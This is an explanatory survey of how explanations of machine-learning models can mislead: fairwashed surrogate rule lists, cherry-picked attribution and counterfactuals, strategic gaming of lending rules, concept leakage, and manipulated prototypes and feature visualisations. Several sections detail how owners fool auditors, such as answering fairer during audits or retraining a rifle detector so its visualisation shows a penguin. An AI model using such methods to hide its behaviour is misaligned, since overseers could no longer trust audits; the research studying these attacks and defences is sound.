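In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested whether misleading summaries change people's judgement. They recruited 47 law students with at least some knowledge of how American judges decide on bail, and asked them which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use. The students unanimously ruled out race and gender. They most wanted the model to use earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court.

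The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students wanted. It was about 83% accurate and made of readable if-then rules, so students could judge it directly. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one of three surrogates, chosen at random, and said whether they trusted the model enough to deploy it.

| Rules shown | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
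|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the percentages are rough. But the contrast between the versions with and without race and gender is too large to dismiss, and the students' written reasons are consistent with it. The researchers had warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the warning evidently did not help much. A fidelity score would not have helped either, because the most misleading surrogate scored within a percentage point of the one that included race and gender.

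A surrogate can leave out race and still reproduce nearly all of the model's decisions, because other facts about a defendant can stand in for race. If the stand-in is perfect, as tax was for income, the surrogate can have a fidelity of 100%. Its gap is then the same as the model's, so anyone who calculates it will find the discrimination that the surrogate's wording hides. This differs from LaundryML's lists, for which the same calculation makes the model look fair.

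The other six students could question the model, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and one of them trusted it. This is very little evidence, but the result makes sense because a reader who can ask about race can find out what the summary left out.

### Choosing the convenient method

A bank can also mislead without designing a surrogate, by choosing whichever standard attribution method gives the most favorable explanation. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six of these methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and SmoothGrad. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words in the same positions. On photographs divided into patches, however, LIME and SHAP shared 95% of their top features. The room for choice therefore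 depends heavily on the data and the methods.

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had met disagreements between explanation methods in their work. In a separate survey of practitioners and researchers, 86% of responses showed that people either settled these disagreements arbitrarily, such as by picking a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them. These people had no reason to deceive anyone, but someone who did could choose the explanation that suited them. Bordt and colleagues argue that nobody can prove such a choice wrong, because a complicated model has no single true reason for its decision. Choosing a different model can also change the explanation. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction quite differently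 for each.

Goethals and colleagues point out that switching explanation methods between applicants might attract attention, because a chart of scores looks nothing like a suggested change. Adjusting the settings of one method is less noticeable.

In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) call this kind of selection cherry-picking when a provider passes over an available explanation that ranks higher by the provider's own criterion. They simulated a provider that avoided any counterfactual involving sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to pick the smallest overall change, an auditor who recalculated ten cases could expose it. When it claimed to change the fewest features, the same ten cases showed no cherry-picking, and only eight of 100 cases did, because counting features produces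 many ties that the provider can break however it likes.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, by an adjustable amount. This leaves a provider fewer conflicting explanations to choose from, but the methods can still agree on a misleading one, and the owner controls the training. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) instead proposes a measure, AXE, for scoring explanations. In a repeat of Slack and colleagues' attack on LIME and SHAP, AXE always rated correct explanations above manipulated ones.

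### Rules that applicants can check

A short rule list is easier to contradict than a page of weights. In the example with 600 applicants, 17 of the 140 refused women could read the published rules and find, without software or help from the bank, that they should have got a loan. If ten of the 140, chosen at random, checked the rules, there is about a 74% chance that at least one would find a contradiction.

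The bank could truthfully reply that every summary has exceptions, but it would find it harder to explain why the list accepts 12% of the women whom the model refused and none of the men it refused. Shamsabadi and colleagues turned this comparison into a test called FRAUD-Detect, which measures how often the surrogate disagrees with the model within each group and raises an alarm if the rates differ too much. In one COMPAS experiment, halving the surrogate's gap quadrupled the difference between these rates.

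An owner who knows about the test can work around it, but a stricter alarm threshold limits how much unfairness the owner can hide. For a COMPAS model with a fairness gap of 21.4 points, the loosest threshold allowed a surrogate with no gap. At half that threshold, the smallest gap the owner could show was 10.7 points. Shamsabadi and colleagues count this as robustness, although the owner can still hide half of the gap.

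FRAUD-Detect also needs the model's decisions and each person's group. An auditor who has those can calculate the gap between groups in the model's decisions for the same people without using an explanation, so the test is more useful for catching a dishonest bank than for finding discrimination. Bordt and colleagues conclude more generally that an examiner who can query the model should test it directly and ignore the provider's explanations.

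An owner can also undermine direct tests by giving fairer answers during an audit. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) simulated several ways of doing this, and almost all could hide the model's unfairness completely. Decisions the bank has already sent to applicants are harder to fake, which is a reason to give people rules they can check against their own letters.

### Using the readable model itself

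In a 2019 article, Cynthia Rudin drew the more radical conclusion that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box models. If the bank decides by the rules it publishes, the explanation cannot differ from the model, and the bank cannot choose a misleading surrogate. The bail study offers some support, since nearly all the students who saw the discriminatory model's own rules rejected the model.

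The mathematics also supports Rudin. The 2021 experiments on the four datasets used software designed to train fair models, because fairwashing and fair training involve the same optimisation problem, which is to imitate a set of decisions as closely as possible while keeping the gap below a limit. In fairwashing, the bank in the example publishes the fairer list but keeps using the old model. If it made its decisions with the list instead, 17 more women would get loans and the smaller gap would be real.

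Simple models also make lies easier to detect. Suppose a bank is known to use a points formula, and it tells a refused applicant that either 10,000 euros more income or five more years in the job would have been just enough. A year in the job then counts as much as 2,000 euros of income. If the bank tells a second applicant that 8,000 euros or two years would have been just enough, a year counts as much as 4,000 euros, and no single points formula fits both statements. A neural network could fit both. Hinns and colleagues argue more generally that limiting a model's complexity rules out some sets of explanations, which can expose cherry-picking.

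The usual objection to requiring simple models is that complex ones often predict better, and Bordt and colleagues accept that the requirement may hold back innovation. They expect readable models to resist manipulation better, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this in an adversarial setting. People may also miss problems in a readable model. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at detecting and correcting a model's mistakes. A readable rule about postcodes can still discriminate by race. The bank also has to show that it uses the rules it publishes, and cryptographic proofs may help with that.

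### Does the risk grow as summaries get simpler?

Some evidence suggests that simpler summaries can make it harder to mislead people. When LaundryML's settings allowed more complex rule lists, the lists' fidelity rose, so the owner had more convincing lists to publish. This is expected, because an owner who may use ten rules can still choose any list with five or fewer. The attribution methods that Krishna and colleagues compared on COMPAS also agreed more on the order of the features when fewer features were listed.

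Short summaries also help a dishonest owner by lowering the standard that an auditor can set. Under the complexity gap theorem, an auditor can't require perfect fidelity from a summary simpler than the model. If the best honest list of three rules agrees with the model on 93% of applicants and a fairwashed one on 92%, no reasonable threshold separates them. If a long honest list reaches 99.5%, the auditor can require 99%, and in the example with 600 applicants, no list that halves the gap can reach that. The closest thing to experimental support for this side of the argument is the ties that Hinns and colleagues found when counting changed features, though they concern the criterion for choosing an explanation more than its length.

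The other experiments show that owners can rig simple summaries, which is a weaker claim than that simplicity makes rigging easier. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave every student readable rules and varied the features in them, so their results concern the content of a summary, not its length. The risk differed between Adult Income and COMPAS even with the same type of formula, which suggests that the data matter at least as much as the form of the summary. Researchers could settle part of the question by running the 2021 optimisation at several list lengths and comparing the best honest list with the best fairwashed one at each length.

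## Telling people what to change: counterfactuals, lasting advice and gaming

A rule list shows how a bank treats everyone, but a refused applicant mostly wants to know what to do next. A counterfactual explanation gives him this in one sentence, and researchers call it "recourse" when he can act on it. But if he needs to save money first, the bank may retrain its model before he has done so. Another applicant may meet the same condition without becoming a better borrower.

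### The nearest file that gets the loan

Finding a counterfactual is an optimisation problem:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ t and x′ ∈ A.

Here x is the applicant's present file, x′ the changed one, d the distance between them, f the model's score and t the threshold. A is the set of files the applicant could reach, which excludes, for example, any file with a lower age. Most software adds d to a penalty for falling short of approval, then adjusts x′ in small steps until the total stops shrinking.

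A counterfactual close to the applicant's own file is easy to understand because he already knows his file, and anything the letter does not mention stays the same. Changing few features keeps the letter short. But the closest file is not always the one with the fewest changes, and which of them is chosen depends on the distance function d.

Suppose Mr Smith tries a second bank, which lends to applicants who score at least 2 and calculates the score as 0.6 × income + 0.8 × savings. One unit of income is 20,000 euros a year and one unit of savings is 10,000 euros. He earns 30,000 euros a year and has saved 7,500, so his score is 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1.5. The smallest change that would qualify him, measured in straight-line distance, is 0.5 units. He would need 0.3 units more income (6,000 euros a year) and 0.4 units more savings (4,000 euros). If only his savings changed, they would have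 to rise by 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 units (6,250 euros). That is a larger change, but it is simpler to explain in a letter.

Adding up the absolute changes reverses the order, because the combined change is then 0.7 and the change in savings is still 0.625. Wachter and colleagues used such a sum, after dividing each change by the feature's typical spread. Their distance therefore tends to produce advice to change few features.

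### Advice that expires

Both pieces of advice put Mr Smith at exactly 2 points. If the bank's threshold has risen to 2.05 by the time he reapplies, the bank will refuse him again. He could aim for 2.3 instead, which would leave a margin of 0.3 against drift. The smallest combined change then grows from 0.5 to 0.8, and the change in savings alone from 0.625 to 1.0, or from 6,250 to 10,000 euros. The letter is as easy to read as before, but both changes are 60% larger.

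The same margin also protects him against a drop in his own income or savings. Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2021) prove in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* that, for a linear model, guarding against any shift of size ε in the applicant's features is equivalent to raising the threshold. When the features don't affect one another, the threshold rises by ε times the length of the weight vector, and that length is 1 for this bank. A margin of 0.3 would therefore cover losing both 3,600 euros of income and 2,400 euros of savings.

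They also prove that, under mild conditions, some arbitrarily small shift always invalidates the advice that requires the least change. If that advice remained valid under every small shift, a slightly smaller change would also have worked. In their experiments, shifts of between a hundredth and a millionth of a standard deviation were enough to invalidate ordinary advice.

Guarding against every possible shift may be more than an applicant wants to pay for. Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Recourse*, let him choose a failure rate r instead. If random errors with standard deviation σ affect each feature, a linear model needs a margin of

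σ × ‖w‖ × Φ⁻¹(1 − r),

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The table applies this to Mr Smith with σ = 0.3, which means typical errors of 6,000 euros in income and 3,000 in savings.

| Extra savings | Margin | Chance that the advice fails |
|---|---|---|
| 6,250 euros | 0 | 50% |
| 10,000 euros | 0.30 | 16% |
| 12,400 euros | 0.49 | 5% |
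| 15,000 euros | 0.70 | 1% |

The first 3,750 euros cut the risk by 34 percentage points, while the last 2,600 cut it by only four. The formula covers advice that people carry out imprecisely, not changes to the model. However, the table would be the same if the threshold drifted at random by the same amount.

### The measured price of durability

*Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju, 2021) introduced ROAR, a method for giving advice that stays valid when the model changes. ROAR alternates between finding the small change in the model's weights that most undermines the current advice and adjusting the advice to withstand it, while keeping the changes the applicant must make small.

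The table compares how ROAR and a Wachter-type search performed on models retrained after the data had changed. "Still valid" is the share of advice that works on the retrained model, and "cost" is the sum of the absolute changes on a standardised scale.

| Change in the data | Model | Still valid, ordinary | Still valid, ROAR | Cost, ordinary | Cost, ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit files, errors corrected | Logistic regression | 54% | 94% | 1.02 | 3.13 |
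| German credit files, errors corrected | Neural network | 47% | 72% | 0.55 | 1.83 |
| Small-business loans, different period | Logistic regression | 31% | 98% | 3.57 | 3.14 |
| Small-business loans, different period | Neural network | 52% | 97% | 3.78 | 4.90 |
| Student grades, different school | Logistic regression | 29% | 67% | 8.37 | 10.88 |
| Student grades, different school | Neural network | 48% | 97% | 10.09 | 21.05 |

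ROAR's advice lasted much better in every row and usually cost more, up to about three times as much. The exception on cost is the logistic regression for business loans, where the ordinary search evidently missed the lowest-cost advice. Another method found advice for that model at a cost of 1.50, but only 16% of it lasted. ROAR also has trouble with neural networks, which it replaces with a local linear approximation. For the German credit network, 22% of ROAR's advice failed even on the original model.

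Pawelczyk and colleagues compared ROAR with their own method, PROBE, by adding small random errors to the advice. For a logistic regression on census data, ordinary advice required a change of size 0.62 and failed 46% of the time, PROBE's required 1.56 and failed 34% of the time, and ROAR's required 3.56 and almost never failed. PROBE required smaller changes than ROAR in this comparison because it tolerated more failures, although the paper's introduction presents it as more robust as well. With a neural network on the same data, the change ROAR required rose to 19.8, against 0.30 for ordinary advice.

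Robust advice can also be harder to read. According to *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024), ROAR changed at least half of the features when the model was linear, and the method of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed all of them. The changes they recommended were up to 30 and 10 times as large, respectively, as those from the paper's own method. For one neural network, the change ROAR recommended was, on average, larger than the distance between the two most dissimilar people in the data. These figures come from a rival method's evaluation, but nobody could follow such advice. The extra features come from how these methods search. The margin itself doesn't require them, since Mr Smith's needed only a larger number in the same sentence.

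A better search might therefore reduce the extra effort that durable advice demands. *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (2025) looks for the least demanding advice that survives any model change up to a given size, which ROAR is not guaranteed to find. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) offers a formal guarantee for model changes of a given size and favours advice that resembles real records. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) accounts for how predictions vary among plausible versions of the model, and reports better durability with competitive results on other measures.

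Probably none of these methods is best in general. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) compared six robust methods and two ordinary ones on the same networks and the same people, under eight kinds of model change. The ranking of the methods depended on the kind of change, and guarantees for bounded changes to a model's parameters were of limited use. A bank would do better to check, using its own past models, how much of last year's advice would still have worked.

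Mr Smith might also prefer a range to a single target. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes work that computes regions of acceptable files. One such region would be "at least 17,500 euros in savings, as long as your income doesn't fall", which is hardly longer than the original advice.

### Who should pay for the margin

All these methods put the burden on the applicant. The bank could instead promise to honour its advice for a year, whatever its new model predicts, and Mr Smith would then need only 6,250 euros. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues object that lending to someone whose circumstances have worsened can hurt both the bank and the borrower, who may default. This objection is strong when the applicant's finances have changed, but much weaker when only the model has changed.

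One proposal is to shift part of the burden to training, with a penalty that makes the model rely more on features people can change and behave almost linearly near real data points. More people could then get robust advice, generally for similar or less effort. Accuracy did not fall on three of the five datasets and fell by at most 3% on the others. For a bank that takes its advice seriously, this seems better than asking every refused applicant to make a larger change.

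### Advice that depends on where the search begins

Software that looks for advice by altering a file in small steps can stop at an acceptable file that is not the closest one to the original. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) showed that a model's owner could exploit this. They built models whose advice looked about equally demanding for two groups in an audit. After a small preset change to the input, the advice required between 1.8 and 20 times less change from the favoured group. In the most extreme case, which used data on American communities, the required change measured 35.7 for mostly Black communities and 35.3 for the others, but the preset change reduced the second figure to 1.8. The models' accuracy stayed within about three percentage points of an ordinary model's.

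Slack and colleagues measured the changes in the easier advice from the original file. That advice had therefore been available to everyone in the favoured group, but the search had failed to find it. Software that always found the nearest file with a different outcome would not miss easier advice, though for a large network this may take far more computing.

Three simpler defences also weakened the manipulation. Starting the search from a randomly altered file cut the advantage to 1.2 times, but accuracy fell from about 81% to 75%. Using a much smaller network also reduced the advantage, with a similar loss of accuracy. Letting the search change fewer features made the manipulation less effective while barely affecting accuracy. It also makes the advice shorter, so in this case legibility and manipulation resistance improve together.

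### Saving money and borrowing it for a week

The applicant can cheat as well. Mr Smith could save 6,250 euros, or borrow it from his brother for a week and show the bank the balance. Both raise his score to 2, but only saving makes him more likely to repay. Similarly, paying off credit card debt makes an applicant more likely to repay, while opening extra cards just raises the score if the model happens to count them in the applicant's favour.

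The bank sees only the applicant's file, so to tell improvement from gaming it must know which features cause repayment and which are only correlated with it. A model trained on past cases does not provide that knowledge.

Moritz Hardt and colleagues gave the problem its standard form in 2016, under the name strategic classification. The decider moves first and commits to a rule f, which gives +1 for approval and −1 for refusal. A person with file x then chooses the file u that maximises

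f(u) − c(x, u),

where c is the cost of the change. Approval is worth 2 more than refusal, so a refused person makes the cheapest successful change if it costs less than 2, and otherwise does nothing. The decider knows this and picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes after everyone has responded.

Suppose it costs 2.5 to raise a score by one point cosmetically, so nobody will fake more than 0.8 points. If the bank wants borrowers with a true score above 2 and sets the threshold at 2, everyone with a true score above 1.2 will get in. If it sets the threshold at 2.8, only people above 2 will find the effort worthwhile, and the bank makes no mistakes. But a sound applicant with a true score of 2.1 now has to raise his score cosmetically by 0.7 points. Protecting the bank against gaming therefore burdens honest applicants, as does the margin that makes advice last.

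### Choosing the advice that pays the bank most

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020), in *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, turned the explanation itself into a move in this game. The bank fixes a lending policy and a limited set of counterfactuals, and gives each refused applicant one of them. The applicant follows it if the better chance of a loan is worth the effort. The bank's average profit is

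average of π(x) × (P(x) − γ),

where π(x) is the probability of lending to someone with file x, P(x) is the probability that this person repays, γ is the break-even point, and the average runs over the files after people have responded.

The bank picks the explanation with the highest P(x) among those an applicant would follow, even if another asks for an easier change. Suppose γ is 0.8, and a modest change would bring Mr Smith to a repayment probability of 0.82 and a harder one to 0.90. The bank gains 0.02 from the first and 0.10 from the second, so it recommends the second as long as he will still make it. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez argue that he is likely to be better off in the long run too. That may be true, but he never learns that he could have made the easier change instead.

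Finding the best set of explanations is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Repeatedly adding the most profitable explanation still achieves at least 63% of the maximum. In simulations with loans from LendingClub and a bank's credit card records, the chosen explanations earned the lender more than secrecy did, and more than giving everyone the advice that was easiest to follow. Profits rose further when the bank optimised its lending policy together with the explanations. That policy is stricter than the usual one because it refuses some people already above the break-even point, if an explanation they could feasibly act on would lead them to become even safer borrowers.

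The optimised explanations for the credit card data also left out people over 60, because younger groups were larger. Requiring explanations for every age group spread the improvement more evenly.

All these gains depend on the assumption that P(x) stays the same after people respond. Someone who moves to a better file must repay as reliably as the people who already had that file. If Mr Smith borrows from his brother and his true repayment probability stays at, say, 0.6, the bank will lose an average of 0.20 on a loan from which it expected to gain 0.10. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez acknowledge that real cases are likely to violate the assumption. Their results show how much a bank can gain when people respond honestly, but not how many people will do so.

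### What secrecy costs

Keeping a rule secret doesn't necessarily prevent gaming, because people who don't know the rule will guess it from what happened to their friends. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a bank that has raised its threshold to allow for gaming and keeps the threshold secret. The paper defines the "price of opacity" as the bank's error rate when people respond to a guess, minus its error rate when they respond to the real rule.

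In the example with a threshold of 2.8, suppose everyone believes it is 2.6. Applicants with true scores between 2.0 and 2.6 polish their files up to 2.6 and stop, and those between 2.6 and 2.8 see no need to do anything. The bank refuses them all, although it wants them as customers and would have approved them if they had known the real threshold. A mistake of 0.2 leads to wrongful refusals across a band 0.8 wide, because people who respond to a threshold tend to stop exactly where they think it is. If people instead believe the threshold is 3.0, only those between 2.0 and 2.2 give up and lose their loans, while others make a larger change than they need.

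Secrecy can also reduce the bank's errors, since a wrong guess may keep out people whom the bank would have approved by mistake. Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy increases errors whenever the share of people whose outcome depends on it is more than twice the bank's error rate under disclosure. Each of these people gets the right decision under either secrecy or disclosure, but not both. The bank's errors about them under disclosure cannot exceed its total errors under disclosure, so when the group is this large, disclosure must be right about most of them and secrecy wrong.

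Ghalme and colleagues then simulated responses with 20,222 loan records from the lending site Prosper. Keeping the rule secret lowered the bank's accuracy by about nine percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few other outcomes, and by about four points even when each had seen 4,096. Among qualified applicants whom the disclosed rule would have approved, about half were refused when they had little information. The people harmed were those with few connections. One simulated applicant would have got the loan with her true file, but she misjudged the rule from her neighbours' refusals, changed her file and was refused.

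The bank in this study had already prepared for fully informed applicants, which favours disclosure. A bank that could predict how people would guess wrong could adjust its rule to those guesses, though Ghalme and colleagues consider this unrealistic. The study also compares secrecy with publishing the whole rule, whereas a counterfactual reveals only one acceptable file. This limited disclosure gives a simple model little protection. If two applicants refused by the second bank compare letters, and each letter gives an exact minimum change, they have two points on a straight line and can work out every other combination of income and savings that the bank accepts.

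### Why applicants may prefer a secret rule

Disclosing a decision rule can benefit the decision-maker even when people game it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users*, analyse a firm that judges people by causal features, which affect their performance, and correlational features, which are only associated with it. Carnegie Mellon University's *Firm Managers May Benefit from Transparency in Machine-Learning Algorithms* (2022) gives the example of a job applicant, for whom training is a causal feature and wearing glasses is a correlational one.

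While the rule is secret, strong candidates who wear glasses can succeed with less training. Once the firm publishes the rule, everyone puts on glasses, so glasses no longer distinguish candidates. Strong candidates now have to invest in training to stand out, which is what the firm wanted. The firm loses a predictive feature but gains better-trained applicants, and under a broad set of conditions it is better off. The applicants are often worse off because they have to train more.

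This mathematical model of hiring leaves out privacy and competition, two common reasons for secrecy, and depends on training being hard to fake. *From Opacity to Transparency*, a study of recruitment, raises the opposite concern that openness may encourage candidates to present themselves deceptively, even if it reduces their stress.

### When a clear explanation helps the decider

The balance depends first on what share of people respond honestly. With the figures from Mr Smith's case, the bank gains 0.10 from each applicant who really improves and loses 0.20 on each who only appears to, so explaining the refusal is profitable as long as fewer than a third of those who respond are faking. A bank that checks payslips with employers can stay under that limit more easily than one that relies on what applicants enter in a form.

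The calculation assumes that applicants do nothing unless they receive an explanation. If they already guess at the rule, keeping it secret has not prevented gaming, and a clear letter mainly corrects the guesses of honest people. The case for explaining is therefore strongest where applicants are poorly informed and the bank has set its threshold to allow for their responses.

A clear explanation harms the decision-maker when it points to a feature that people can easily change without improving, and the model has no good replacement for that feature once everyone has changed it. For example, a bank that relied heavily on the number of credit cards could be harmed by sending applicants a letter that explained this. The bank would have the same problem without the letter once enough applicants had worked out the pattern, but the letter would make it happen sooner.

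A larger margin gives some protection if bigger changes are harder to fake, but none against a forger who can type 10,000 as easily as 6,250. Careful wording can do more. Someone told to "show savings of 17,500 euros" might borrow the money from a brother, but "keep savings of 17,500 euros for six months" is just as easy to understand and much harder to satisfy with borrowed money.

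## Concepts, prototypes and features inside neural networks

A counterfactual explains a decision through input features such as income or savings. A photograph has only pixels, so researchers who explain image and language models often look inside the network for activations that rise and fall with concepts such as "wheel", "tremor" or "insecure employment". These explanations are easy to read, but a short name or a picture covers only part of what makes an activation rise, and the rest can vary without the reader noticing.

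### Directions that stand for ideas

Researchers call the intermediate numbers in a network's layers activations. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, define a feature of the network as

f(x) = v · g(x),

where g(x) is the list of activations for input x and v is a direction, meaning a list of weights for combining them. If v gives weight to only one number, the feature is a single neuron. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so recent work mostly uses directions that combine many of them.

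A concept activation vector is a direction in a network's activation space, derived from examples. In Been Kim and colleagues' 2018 method, the user collects inputs that show a concept and inputs that do not, then fits a flat boundary between the two groups' activations. The vector is perpendicular to this boundary and points toward the concept's side. If a small step along the vector for "stripes" raises the network's score for "zebra", the score is sensitive to stripes. A simpler method is to subtract the average activation of the inputs without the concept from that of the inputs with it.

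The concept vector also picks up any other difference between the two groups. Suppose a bank's network has two internal numbers, the first rising with job insecurity and the second with youth. Applicants with insecure jobs average (3, 2) and the others average (1, 1), because people in insecure jobs also tend to be younger. The difference, (2, 1), becomes the vector for "insecure employment". An older temporary worker at (3, 0) scores 2 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 6. A very young applicant with a permanent job, at (1, 4), also scores 6, mostly because of age. Choosing examples of the same age would remove the problem, but the user would first have to think of age as a possible cause.

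### What leaks through a concept bottleneck

The second stage of a concept bottleneck model receives only the named concepts from the first, so a doctor could read a diagnosis of Parkinson's disease as a consequence of "increased tremors". Most of these models represent a concept by a degree of confidence, such as 0.7, instead of a yes or no. These values can carry extra information about the input, which the second stage then uses. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) calls this information leakage.

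Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, built a bottleneck model to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Its only concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", and the data contained no fours or fives. A model that relied on the true concept labels should therefore have been right 50% of the time. The bottleneck model was right 69% of the time, even though the researchers had trained the stage that predicts concepts without odd/even labels. The model's confidence that a digit was a four depended on the digit's general shape, which also helps to separate odd digits from even ones.

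Leakage can also hide a missing concept. In a second experiment, the answer was yes if at least two of three independent conditions held, but the bottleneck had labels for only two of them. Mahinpei and colleagues measured success by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A network that received the true yes-or-no values of the two labelled conditions reached 0.875, the best possible from those values alone, because when they disagree the answer depends on the third condition. The bottleneck model reached 0.999, so its two confidence values must have carried information about the third condition. A bank's model could leak postcodes in the same way, by reporting 0.71 for "insecure employment" in one postcode and 0.74 in another. A reader would take both figures to mean "probably", but the second stage could use the difference to tell the postcodes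 apart.

Mahinpei and colleagues added an unlabelled slot for whatever the named concepts left out, but it did not reliably capture the missing condition. They also tried making the concept values uncorrelated, but this failed because uncorrelated quantities can still carry information about each other.

Rounding each concept to yes or no works better but lowers accuracy. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) did this on artificial data whose concepts were irrelevant to the answer, and accuracy fell from a high level to about 50%, as it should have. Many rounded concepts together can still leak information, since ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 kinds of input. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount about the digits.

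They also see a use for leakage. If a model does much better with confidence values than with rounded ones, its list of concepts is probably incomplete or irrelevant, and experts can revise it. Judging by its title, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) goes further.

### Prototypes that look alike only to the network

A prototype network explains a classification by comparison: this bird belongs to a certain species because its head looks like that head. ProtoPNet, a widely used design, turns each patch of the image into a vector z and compares it with a stored prototype p using the score

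s = log [ (‖z − p‖ + 1) / (‖z − p‖ + ε) ],

where ε is a small constant. The closer the vectors, the higher the score. The network keeps the highest score for each prototype and predicts the species from these scores. At the end of training, each prototype takes the value of the nearest patch from a real training image, so that the user has something to look at.

Users judge whether an image resembles a prototype by looking at the two pictures, while the network compares vectors. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether these judgments agree, using photographs of 200 bird species. The researchers changed pixels by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, which people could not see. The networks still named the right species, but now matched a prototype of a bird's head to another bird's stomach. In a larger test on 200 images, the researchers moved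 at least one of the five best-matching prototypes to the wrong place in 99.5% of images for one network and 93% for another.

In the second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the photographs of half the species as low-quality JPEG files, as might happen when images come from different sources. The trained networks classified about 80% to 82% of test images correctly when the images had the same pattern of compression, but only 45% to 50% when they were the uncompressed originals. The networks had evidently learned to use the compression marks. The explanations, which nobody had deliberately tampered with, still showed one bird's head beside another and gave no sign of the compression.

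Reducing the accidental problem sacrificed much less accuracy than reducing the deliberate one. Adversarial training cut the success rate of the tampering from 99.5% to 34% for the first network and from 93% to 27% for the second, but it also lowered their accuracy from 76% to 56% and from 80% to 59%, respectively. Compressing training images at random made the similarity scores less erratic but did not eliminate the problem. Accuracy on uncompressed photographs was then 76% to 78%, about the same as for networks trained only on uncompressed ones.

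### Pictures of what a unit detects

Feature visualisation makes a picture of roughly what most activates a unit in a network (a neuron, a group of neurons or a direction in activation space). The method starts with random noise, then repeatedly works out which small changes to the picture would raise the unit's activation and makes them. Shifting or rotating the picture slightly between steps helps to produce recognisable shapes.

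Knowing which images activate a unit most and least reveals little about its response to other images. If a unit's activation always lies between 0 and 1, guessing 0.5 for every image is never wrong by more than 0.5. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann et al., 2023) proves that, for neural networks in general, knowing the images with the highest and lowest activation cannot guarantee a smaller maximum error, because another network can always have the same two images and respond very differently to those in between. A better guarantee requires strong knowledge of the unit, for example that its response is a linear function of a single input.

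This is a worst case, and visualisations could still be informative about real networks, so Geirhos and colleagues tested an ordinary image classifier, Inception-V1. They compared its activations for the visualisation of a class, such as "cat", with its activations for real photographs. In the first two thirds of the layers, the visualisation resembled photographs of its own class about as little as photographs of other classes. The resemblance grew only in the last third.

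A dishonest owner can also exploit the gap between synthetic pictures and photographs. Geirhos and colleagues added a switch to the network that made the units respond differently to synthetic pictures, much like the switch that misled LIME and SHAP. The visualisations could then show anything, including the Mona Lisa, while accuracy fell from 69.1% to 68.7%. An auditor who inspected the network's structure could find such a switch.

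Bareeva and colleagues avoided the switch by retraining the existing network. The visualisation for "wolf spider" took on the eyes and fur of a Dalmatian, and accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%. They then took a weapon detector that classified every assault rifle as harmless and changed the visualisation of its assault-rifle feature to a penguin. The feature still recognised rifles as well as before, so an auditor who relied on the visualisations would have missed the flaw. Large networks were easier to alter. In one set of tests, the manipulation reduced accuracy by 30 to 51 percentage points in the narrowest networks and by only 2 to 5 in the widest.

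Looking at the real photographs that most activate a unit is an easy defence. For the altered rifle feature, the top 100 photographs were largely unchanged and included no penguins. But the check requires test images that contain whatever the unit detects, and an auditor may not have them. Geirhos and colleagues point out that other researchers have manipulated the top photographs too.

### From an activation to a named feature

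Bottlenecks and concept vectors require someone to list the concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no list. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, so that a few of them are enough to rebuild any activation approximately. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write it as

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

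Here h is the list of activations, and z contains one number per feature, which is zero if the feature is inactive and positive otherwise. The function σ sets most of these numbers to zero, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Training minimises the loss

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α R(z),

where R(z) penalises activity and α sets the strength of the penalty. In the basic version, σ is ReLU and R(z) is the sum of the numbers in z. A popular alternative, TopK, keeps the k largest numbers and drops the penalty.

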